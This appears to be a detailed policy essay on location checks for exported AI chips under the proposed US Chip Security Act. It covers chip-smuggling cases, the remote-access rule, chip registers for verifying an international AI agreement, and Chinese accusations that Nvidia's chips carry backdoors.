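CNAS (2025) describes its estimate as an extrapolation from known cases. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is close, but it supports the CNAS estimate less than an independent one would, because Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model to count dealers.

Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The innocent discrepancies common in trade statistics can't easily explain a gap of $3.2 billion. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips explicitly named in documents and found much less: 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia,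 and 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. It considers these totals almost certainly too low.

Two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known diversion cases. Large schemes are easier to discover, so actual diversion is probably less concentrated. But if the true share is anywhere near this, a location check covering only the largest buyers in Southeast Asia could still matter a great deal.

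### The servers that went to Company-1

The larger of the two cases became public in March 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers meant for Chinese customers. The buyer allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, had a shipping firm repack them in unmarked boxes, and sent many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. No court has ruled on these allegations.

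Inspections failed to expose the scheme for a while because the defendants allegedly staged thousands of replica servers, first for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later for a visit by Commerce officials. Surveillance cameras filmed the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

A location check would very probably have raised an alarm. The real chips were in China or on their way there, so none could have sent a quick signed reply to a landmark server near Company-1's warehouse. Buyers need time to install servers, so the alarm would have come after a delay. With a 90-day grace period, chips delivered in mid-2024 would have been overdue by that autumn. The $510 million shipment would have become overdue in about August 2025, months after it had left. The check could have prevented that shipment only if someone had already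 acted on the missing replies from earlier chips.

If the $2.5 billion of servers had been sold evenly over 24 months and the manufacturer had stopped after six, Company-1 would have received about $625 million of them, and the other three-quarters would have gone elsewhere. Prosecutors allege that the scheme grew bolder over time, so stopping then would probably have kept even more of the servers from Company-1.

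Company-1 could have said the servers weren't responding because they were in storage, but an official could have tested that claim by choosing 50 of them for the company to unpack and switch on.

The alarm should go directly to the Bureau of Industry and Security, or at least to the chip's designer as well as the company that sold the server, because a senior insider at that company could explain away a failed check. One defendant sat on the manufacturer's board, and the defendants allegedly sent its compliance team false documents about who would use the servers.

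### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

Megaspeed's case is less clear, because nobody has established that it diverted any chips. The Singaporean company, founded in 2023, won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Free Malaysia Today. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. When Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites, it found servers holding about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for Megaspeed having diverted none.

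A ping check could have narrowed this down quickly by listing the chips that replied from near their declared sites. Megaspeed would then have had to account for the rest by serial number. Nvidia's inspectors had a harder time. Mollman reports that Huang told senators Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after getting the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". A ping check would also have helped an honest company. Megaspeed says it takes export rules "extremely seriously", and it has now hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

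But a lack of information was only part of the problem. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken over what is now a criminal investigation. So the government waited at least four months after becoming suspicious to ask for those records. A list of 50,000 chips that had not responded to location checks would have been much stronger evidence than "suspicious activity" and might have shortened that delay, but location checks can't force an agency to act quickly.

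A dated record of failed checks would also help to settle what each side knew, which matters because many export offences depend on knowledge. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, and that a Republican senator wants to see the letters in which Commerce may have warned the company. A seller would find it difficult to plead ignorance if it had kept shipping to a buyer after thousands of that buyer's chips had failed to respond.

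A single server rack is the clearest test of what knowing chips' locations would achieve. In November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a 72-GPU rack built by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that Gigabyte then said it had shipped the server to Malaysia.

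If Gigabyte is right, this rack is the kind of case the check is meant to catch. A reply from Shanghai to a landmark server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms by fibre, while a chip in Johor could reply in 2 ms. The rack would have failed the check from the day it was due to be running in Malaysia. Instead, the public learned about it from journalists. However, its 72 chips are a small part of Malaysia's imports, and investigators would have had to pick them out from every other chip that failed that month.

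### What follows an alarm

A chip works just as well after it fails a location check, so the owner of the rack in Shanghai could have trained models on it for years after an alarm. The alarm also would not help to prosecute the dealer who sold the rack there, because selling chips that the United States restricts is not a crime in China.

The benefit comes from stopping the next sale, which can easily fail. Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia had cut it off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*), although some may have been ordered earlier, and Megaspeed also had another supplier. One company's "no sell" list does not bind the server makers that buy its chips and resell them, whereas a government blacklist binds every seller. By late November 2026 Megaspeed was on an American blacklist, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres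 to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysian data centres had been advised not to host or serve it. An alarm is much more useful if it leads to a measure like this blacklisting.

Smugglers can respond by setting up a new company for each order and abandoning it before a location check reveals that the chips are missing. Sellers could make this harder by delivering in instalments. If a new buyer could receive only $50 million of servers until checks had shown them in the right place for three months, diverting $2.5 billion of servers would take 50 companies instead of one, each with its own directors, premises and false papers. The Chip Security Act does not mention instalments, but they may be the best use of location checks, because they would limit how many chips a buyer could divert as well as revealing the loss.

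It is harder to judge whether fear of the check would deter smugglers. Epoch AI thinks restricted chips may resell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. On $2.5 billion of servers, that is a mark-up of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, enough to cover the loss of many abandoned companies. Even so, the risk of prison would deter some people. The most serious charge in the Company-1 case carries up to 20 years, though one of the three defendants is a fugitive. Evertiq reports that the American government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration. Location checks would make such cases easier to start and prove, and I expect they would mainly deter people who live where they can be arrested.

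Courts in other countries could also use the evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported hardware. The Singaporean investigations concern false declarations about where servers were going, so a log showing that a server never responded from its declared destination would be directly relevant.

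The check would achieve less for small shipments. A dozen chips sold to a university through a trading company would fail to respond, just as Company-1's would, but an agency with so few officers abroad would rarely have time to investigate.

### Chips that never leave Malaysia

Chinese laboratories can use chips abroad without smuggling them, and those chips would pass a location check. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Others rent chips abroad over the internet.

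This was generally legal until last month. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An American company needed a licence to send a chip to Shenzhen, but a data centre in Johor generally didn't need one to let a company in Shenzhen use the same chip remotely.

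Smuggling may account for only part of the gap. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from domestic chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips rented abroad. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese companies dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia.

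The Commerce Department addressed this separately with its remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so renting out roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

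The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after importing its chips may also need a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

The rule's weak point is that it depends on what the exporter knows. A Chinese laboratory could rent chips through an unrelated company in Singapore, and the exporter might not know. Enforcing the rule depends on customer records, payments and contracts, which a ping-based location check does not provide.

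Location checks will be more useful if the remote-access rule works, because Chinese companies that can no longer rent chips will have more reason to smuggle them. If the rule fails, smugglers' customers can rent chips instead. So supporters of the Act have a good reply to the complaint that rented chips make location checks pointless, as long as the government enforces the new rule.

The rule also means that BIS could demand location checks on new shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries without waiting for Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, because it can attach conditions to the licences it now requires for them. These checks would not cover the American-owned buyers that are exempt.

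### Counting chips for an AI agreement

The other aim, lasting influence over how China's computing is governed, matters most to people worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Many of them want governments to be able to limit the largest training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Chips are the easiest part of a training run to count, because data and algorithms can be copied without a trace.

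The idea of governing AI through its chips is a few years old. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS proposed security features on AI chips that would let governments enforce rules such as export controls. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking what they were used for.

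A simple calculation shows why such a cap needs a count:

chips needed = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of time usefully employed × seconds)

If an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, breaking it with a 100-day run would take about 29,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used for training, and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the number of chips needed is 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶).

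Inspectors would therefore have to be confident that no party had 29,000 chips they did not know about. Current estimates are far too uncertain for that. The top and bottom of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 45 such runs at once. A register of where each exported chip was, and which chips had stopped responding, could greatly reduce this uncertainty.

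Knowing where chips are, and not just how many there are, is useful because large training runs work best when the chips are close together with very fast connections. 29,000 chips in one building therefore deserve more attention than the same number scattered over 40 cities. Inspectors would also know where to go and could compare the declared number of chips at a site with the building's size and electricity supply. Ordinary ping checks are too coarse to show that chips share a building, though checks using a landmark server on the site could.

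Knowing where those 29,000 H100s are doesn't tell us whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, which inspectors would later check against the developer's record of the training run. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Location checks are the easy part of such a system and the only part that engineers could roll out next year.

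### A register without Chinese chips

Leaving Huawei's chips off the register does not matter for denial, but it is a serious gap for an agreement, even though Chinese output is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But an inspector cares about the absolute amount of unregistered computing power, and even a small share of a very large total can be enough for a forbidden run. ChinaTalk cites a worldwide stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents from the leading designers. A register that covered 98% of a stock that size would miss 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nearly 14 of the forbidden runs.

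Chinese chips are also used in large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. The Horinger site runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, so even a complete register of Western chips would not include it.

The register would still be useful for estimating how much AI computing power China can use. ChinaTalk adds up four sources: chips bought legally, chips smuggled in, chips made at home and chips used remotely abroad. A good register would limit the estimate of newly smuggled chips to the number that had gone missing. It would also show how many Western chips were in places where Chinese companies might rent them. Analysts could then concentrate on domestic production, which they can estimate from supplies of memory and chipmaking equipment. This would help an American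 negotiator judge whether a Chinese declaration was plausible, but could not verify it.

China would want the same assurance about American chips, and the Chip Security Act would not provide it. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, where the Act does not apply, and about 10% is in China, where Nvidia has stopped selling. So the Act's register would mainly cover the remaining 18%. It could reveal whether either side was hiding Western chips in a third country, and it would give engineers practice in running a large system of checks. The United States and China, the two countries an agreement would most need to bind, would have to negotiate the other 82% between themselves, and they could then require the check on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

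## China's fear of backdoors and whether a location check is one

In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials accused Nvidia of selling chips that others could secretly track and shut down. At the time, the Chip Security Act was still a bill, and Nvidia had released no location software. The officials mostly cited public statements by Americans as evidence.

### The summons over the H20

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, in the spring of 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain backdoors that their makers could use to switch on a microphone or collect data. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

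Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gave two reasons: that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and "remote shutdown" was already mature. The statement did not name the experts or cite any test of an H20.

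*Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), from CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, named Senator Cotton, the Act's sponsor in the Senate, as one of the lawmakers. The only expert it quoted was Representative Foster, who had said that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. His remark was about tracking, so it doesn't support the claim about remote shutdown.

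A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the largest fine Nvidia risked at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the more serious threat. In 2023 the CAC opened a review of Micron, an American memory company, which the company failed 51 days later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips.

In a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", Chinese state media demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. A week later, an outlet tied to the internet regulator published a technical analysis that warned of surveillance and data theft and called for stronger checks on imported chips' firmware, MLex (2025) reported. On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster alleged that a hardware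 backdoor could shut the H20 down remotely.

Nvidia denied all of it, first in a short statement on the evening of the summons and then in a blog post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia addressed the post to Washington as much as to Beijing. It criticised "pundits and policymakers" who wanted built-in controls, and argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post did not discuss location checks, but it distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user". That left room for the location software that Nvidia was demonstrating privately within a few months.

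### Four versions of a location check

A backdoor is an undisclosed way for someone other than the owner to read data from a device or control it. A location check is therefore not a backdoor if a published law requires it and it works as its maker has described. But this won't reassure every buyer, because a kill switch announced in the sales contract would not be a backdoor either. A buyer also needs to know whether they can refuse the check, whether outsiders can confirm what it does, and who can change it.

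| Version of the check | Can the owner refuse it? | Can outsiders confirm what it does? | Is it a backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, and the owner can switch it off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required, in firmware that outsiders can inspect | No | Yes | No |
| Required, in closed firmware that the vendor can update | No | No | Not as announced, but an update could add one |
| Widened later to report workloads | No | Only if the firmware is open | Yes if the change is secret; otherwise it is open surveillance |

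Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was initially close to the first version. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. According to a later technical post by Nvidia, the program on the customer's machine is open source and cannot change the chip's settings. Customers can save a sample of its output to see what it collects. The program collects far more than a location check needs, including power use, temperature and how busy each chip is. This data could show when a laboratory is training a model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right that a bare ping would reveal much less than the monitoring Nvidia already promotes.

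Only the program on the customer's machine is open. The chip's firmware is closed, and Nvidia runs the service that determines whether a chip's signed evidence is valid. The tool has also been mandatory for foreign neoclouds since 30 November. China is mostly unaffected for now, because the tool can verify the identity of Blackwell and Rubin chips but not of Hopper chips such as the H200, the most advanced chip China may legally import.

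If a location check is required but runs in inspectable firmware, the owner can't refuse it but can see exactly what data leaves the building, because the server relays every message. Malicious firmware could hide stolen data in only one place, the random value that common signature methods include. That value could carry up to about 48 bytes, which is far too little for an AI model but enough for an encryption key. A signature method that allows only one valid answer to each challenge would prevent this. A buyer might still resent the requirement, but would have little technical reason to fear it.

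The fear becomes reasonable when the required check is in closed firmware that the vendor can update. Today, a cautious owner of a closed chip can defend against a backdoor by keeping the chip off the internet and refusing updates. A ping check needs an outside connection. If the landmark server accepts replies only from the latest firmware, the owner also has to install every update without being able to read it. Even if the first version of the check is harmless, the owner then depends on Nvidia's honesty and on what the American government can order Nvidia to do. The Act's inspection option would preserve both defences, but only for buyers whom Commerce allows to use it.

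The Action Fund's defence of the ping check doesn't address this difference. It quotes Nvidia as agreeing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the word "optional", which comes immediately before that phrase in Nvidia's post. A legally required check isn't optional, whoever installs the software.

If Commerce or Nvidia later expanded the location check to report what a chip was running, the chip's owner would be right to object, even if they announced the change. The report might show that the chip was training a large model. That information is commercially valuable, and in a military laboratory it is a state secret.

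### What the order would show

A Chinese official could accept that the ping reveals almost nothing and still object to the law behind it. Washington would have ordered an American company to change what its chips report, and the company would have complied. The Act also lets Commerce require "enhancements" later, and Americans have published proposals for what those might be. In January 2024, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out, the research organisation RAND described chips that would do only a set amount of processing before their owner had to renew a licence. Foster, whom CGTN quoted on tracking, is planning a licensing bill along similar lines.

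Washington has reasoned the same way about Huawei. Its case against the company's network equipment rested largely on what Beijing could order Huawei to do, and it did not wait for proof of a backdoor. ThePrint's *China doesn't trust Nvidia chips* reports that Chinese analysts accuse Washington of hypocrisy, and that one commentator compared buying the H20 to buying a lock when the seller keeps the master key.

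Supporters of the Act reply that it cannot be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing. The Action Fund overstates this by writing that the Act "explicitly forbids" them, since Commerce could still require them under other laws. A better reply is that Nvidia could already push harmful updates without the Act. Anyone who bought an H20 in 2025 relied on closed firmware and drivers from an American company. A government that wanted a secret function would also be unlikely to start with a public bill and a published rule.

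This reply answers the claim that the Act would create a new technical power, but not the concern about legal precedent. Nvidia has strong reasons to resist a secret order, because discovery could ruin its business abroad. A public requirement that also binds its rivals would be much harder to refuse, and each one Nvidia met would make the next easier to demand. The Act would therefore affect Nvidia's ability to refuse such demands more than its technical control over chips. That is a reasonable worry for a foreign government, though a less alarming one than the backdoor that the CAC alleged.

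### Whether the check adds weaknesses

Even buyers who trust Washington could worry about hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that adding a mechanism to a chip gives attackers something new to exploit, and that a flaw found in an exported chip would also expose the same chips in American military and government systems. An attacker might learn where sensitive chips are, or disable them.

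The Center was writing about the Act's first version, which told Commerce to study ways to change how smuggled chips work. The Center's warning that attackers could shut down whole systems applies to a kill switch. Its prediction that chips would need extra components and more power doesn't fit a ping check in firmware, since signing 20 random numbers a day would take a chip less than a second. The Standard cites software experts who thought Nvidia could verify locations without weakening its products' security.

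A ping check still carries some risk. Its code can be short, but it would run in firmware, where a mistake can be serious, and it would handle messages from outside. If the chip answered anyone who sent it a challenge, strangers could time the replies to locate it. The landmark server should therefore sign its challenges so that the chip can ignore all others. The Center also warns that old chips would keep old flaws, which is a fair concern because a chip may run for years after its maker stops updating it.

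Stolen records may be a bigger danger than the ping. The Action Fund reassures buyers that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But the Act would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and a spy who copied that record would learn far more than from any single ping. Commerce could limit the damage by recording only a country or region for each chip, though auditors would need the exact site.

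### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy both cite the Clipper chip as a warning. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it to encrypt telephone calls, and the Clinton administration announced it in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key. Every call carried a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the call's own key in encrypted form. Investigators with legal authority could combine the two halves of the chip's key, use it to decrypt the call's key and listen.

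In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that the Clipper chip tested whether the field was genuine with a checksum only 16 bits long. That allowed just 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed, and then make calls that the government could not unlock. The Center wrongly describes this flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. For location checks, it is a better warning about evasion than about break-ins. The government had given up on Clipper by 1996, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

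The comparison with Clipper fails on what the government would get, because Clipper gave access to the content of calls, whereas a ping gives only a chip's maximum distance from a landmark server. The Clipper agencies also had to store secrets that could unlock every user's calls if stolen. A landmark server stores no such secrets, because it needs only the public half of a chip's key to check a signature. The Action Fund adds that Clipper needed new hardware and used a secret algorithm. A ping check needs no new hardware on recent Nvidia chips, but it could also be secret, because the Act does not require anyone to publish the firmware.

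Like Clipper, a location check gives foreign customers a reason to distrust an American product. Clipper was designed to serve the American government as well as the owner, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose keys that government held. American companies warned that it would reduce their exports. Clipper lost buyers even though no misuse of the keys was known. The Act would be more coercive in one way, because private buyers were free to choose a telephone without Clipper, while Commerce could require a location check on every covered chip sold to a given country.

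### Disclosure and inspection

Another suspicion about the NSA shows how much disclosure matters. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, relies on curves defined by fixed numbers that every user shares. The NSA supplied the "seed" numbers that determined several of the curves in a standard adopted in 2000, and never explained where the seeds came from. Some cryptographers worried that the agency knew of a weakness affecting, say, one curve in a million, and had tried seeds until it found one that produced a weak curve.

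On 16 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that an internal Claude model had worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result, so sceptics need not take the word of the NSA or Anthropic.

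Suspicion has also proved well founded. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in another American standard, could have kept a secret value that let them predict its output. Leaked NSA documents strengthened the suspicion in 2013, and the American standards agency withdrew the generator the next year. Washington had vouched for both standards, and a foreign buyer had no way to tell which suspicion was justified.

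Nvidia's denial in 2025 has the same limitation, since a dishonest company would have issued the same denial. Nvidia could publish the location check's source code so that outsiders could compile it and confirm that the result is identical to the file installed on chips. The chip would then sign a measurement of the firmware it is running, as Blackwell chips already can, and the owner would compare that with the published file. Nvidia could also publish each update a few months before requiring it, which would give a laboratory in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur time to inspect the changes, although urgent security fixes would need a faster route.

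Britain's experience with Huawei shows why matching the code to the device matters. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment. In 2018 the board overseeing the centre reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not show that the source code they had read was the code running in the networks. An AI chip's signed measurement of its code would help, provided the part of the chip that does the measuring reports accurately. To test that, a laboratory would have to take sample chips apart, and even then it could miss a well-hidden circuit.

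Publishing the location check's code would also leave the rest of the firmware closed. Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep it closed, because rivals could learn from it. Inspection could therefore show that the location check is not a backdoor, but it could not show that the chip has no backdoors elsewhere. The Chinese commentators who demanded "security proofs" in 2025 were asking about the whole chip, which is much harder to prove free of backdoors.

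### How sincere the accusation was

The timing suggests a bargaining tactic. Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales again. The state media campaign also included complaints unrelated to backdoors. The broadcaster's affiliated account called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

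The best-known attack, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", had less authority behind it than many news reports implied. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language, found that it never appeared in the printed *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The paper's commentary account posted it on WeChat with a video of its young author, who did not use the title reserved for commentaries that express the leadership's view. The China Media Project calls it an "attack-dog tactic". This is good evidence about the commentary but not about the summons, which a regulator issued under three named laws.

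Other evidence suggests the concern is real. The Ministry of State Security published its warning before the summons and did not mention Nvidia in the passages that Geopolitechs translates. In August 2025 officials discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That emphasis fits a fear of espionage better than a wish only to help Huawei, which would have made the largest orders the priority, whoever placed them. That autumn, regulators told new data centres with state funding to use Chinese AI chips, according to DW's *媒體：中國下令數據中心須採用國產AI晶片*, which cites Reuters. That order fits either motive, since it covered foreign chips in general.

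Beijing's handling of the H200 is also ambiguous. When officials approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, they required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). A backdoor could be used to steal ByteDance's data in Malaysia as easily as in Beijing, so the condition looks more like protection for Chinese chipmakers than a defense against spying. But it would limit the damage on the mainland if Washington switched the chips off.

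Chinese comment on the Act itself has become less specific as the Act has come closer to passing. In August 2025 Durdu (2025), in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for CGTN, accepted that the bill addressed legitimate security concerns but warned that the tracking could help attackers and erode trust even among American allies. Durdu preferred the trackers that American authorities had placed in some chip shipments, because these put no surveillance inside the chip. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, China's embassy in Washington complained of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Its statement, as quoted by Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, does not mention backdoors. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *外交部回应美国政府调查涉英伟达芯片一事*, reported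 that a foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in November about the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips, replied only that China's position on American chip exports was consistent.

If fear of backdoors were Beijing's main objection, its diplomats would have had good reason to raise it then, when the Act was close to becoming law. Their failure to mention it makes it more likely that the objection is tactical, though an embassy responding to three bills at once might have chosen a complaint that applied to all of them. Most likely, Chinese security agencies do distrust American chips, and other officials publicise that distrust when it helps in a negotiation or supports domestic industry.

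Publishing the firmware could reassure a Chinese internet company that wants Nvidia's performance and needs to satisfy its regulator. It would do little to reassure people such as Ni Guangnan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who argues, according to ThePrint, that real security comes from self-reliance and that China must control the whole supply chain. Ni objects to depending on any foreign supplier, so his objection would apply equally to an American chip with no location check.

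## Whether location checks would speed China's move to its own chips

China was developing its own AI chips years before anyone in Congress proposed tracking American ones, so critics can only claim that location checks would make China replace Western chips sooner than it otherwise would. CSIS predicts that Beijing will portray even limited tracking as American overreach, and that this will reinforce its drive for domestic chips. Beijing probably would portray tracking that way, but it could do so without changing its chip policy.

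### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Beijing sets up a national fund for chip companies and publishes Made in China 2025, a plan for self-sufficiency in key industries |
| 2019 | Washington restricts sales to Huawei, and Huawei launches the Ascend 910, an AI chip for data centres |
| October 2022 | The United States starts requiring licences for the most powerful AI chips |
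| May 2024 | Beijing sets up a third chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (over $47 billion) |
| April 2025 | Washington blocks sales of the H20 |
| May 2025 | Members of Congress introduce the Chip Security Act |
| July–August 2025 | Washington allows H20 sales again; Chinese officials summon Nvidia and discourage companies from buying the chip |
| Autumn 2025 | Chinese regulators tell new state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips |
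| January 2026 | Beijing approves some H200 purchases, with conditions |

The Act cannot have caused anything China did before May 2025. By then, China had pursued industrial policy for a decade and created three state funds. American export controls had also given it a reason to hurry, and CSIS notes that Beijing used the controls to justify large investments in Biren and Moore Threads, two Chinese chip designers.

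The location-check proposal may have contributed to Beijing's restrictions on foreign chips, which came after the Act's introduction. The regulator that summoned Nvidia cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. But the H20 affair explains the restrictions at least as well. When Washington lifted its three-month block on sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The block and Lutnick's remark gave Chinese planners reason to want a domestic supplier even without location checks.

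A location check could add to these motives by making Chinese officials take the danger of remote control more seriously, even though a ping check can't switch anything off. Remote control would threaten the chips a Chinese company is already running, whereas export licences threaten only its future purchases.

Location checks could also speed the move to Chinese chips by reducing smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 280,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025. If location checks stopped a tenth of that, Chinese companies would have to replace 28,000 H100-equivalents, and some of them would turn to Huawei. This would happen even if every Chinese buyer trusted Nvidia, and hiring more export officers would have the same effect. The objection therefore applies to any enforcement of export controls, and it is a strong one only for people who oppose the controls themselves.

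### The H200 approval of January 2026

In late January 2026 Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200*, a Reuters report. Earlier that month, Chinese customs officials had been telling shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. Huawei's chips rivalled the H20 by then but were still far behind the H200.

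China relented six months after the backdoor accusation, while the Chip Security Act was before Congress and a month after Nvidia announced software that can locate its chips. That timing suggests that fear of tracking was not driving Chinese policy.

The approval is an imperfect test of how Beijing would treat a compulsory check. Nvidia's software was optional and, as The Standard reported, would come to other chips before the H200, so Beijing was approving a chip for which American law required no location check. The approval does show that suspicion of Nvidia, even when voiced publicly by officials, was not enough to stop large purchases.

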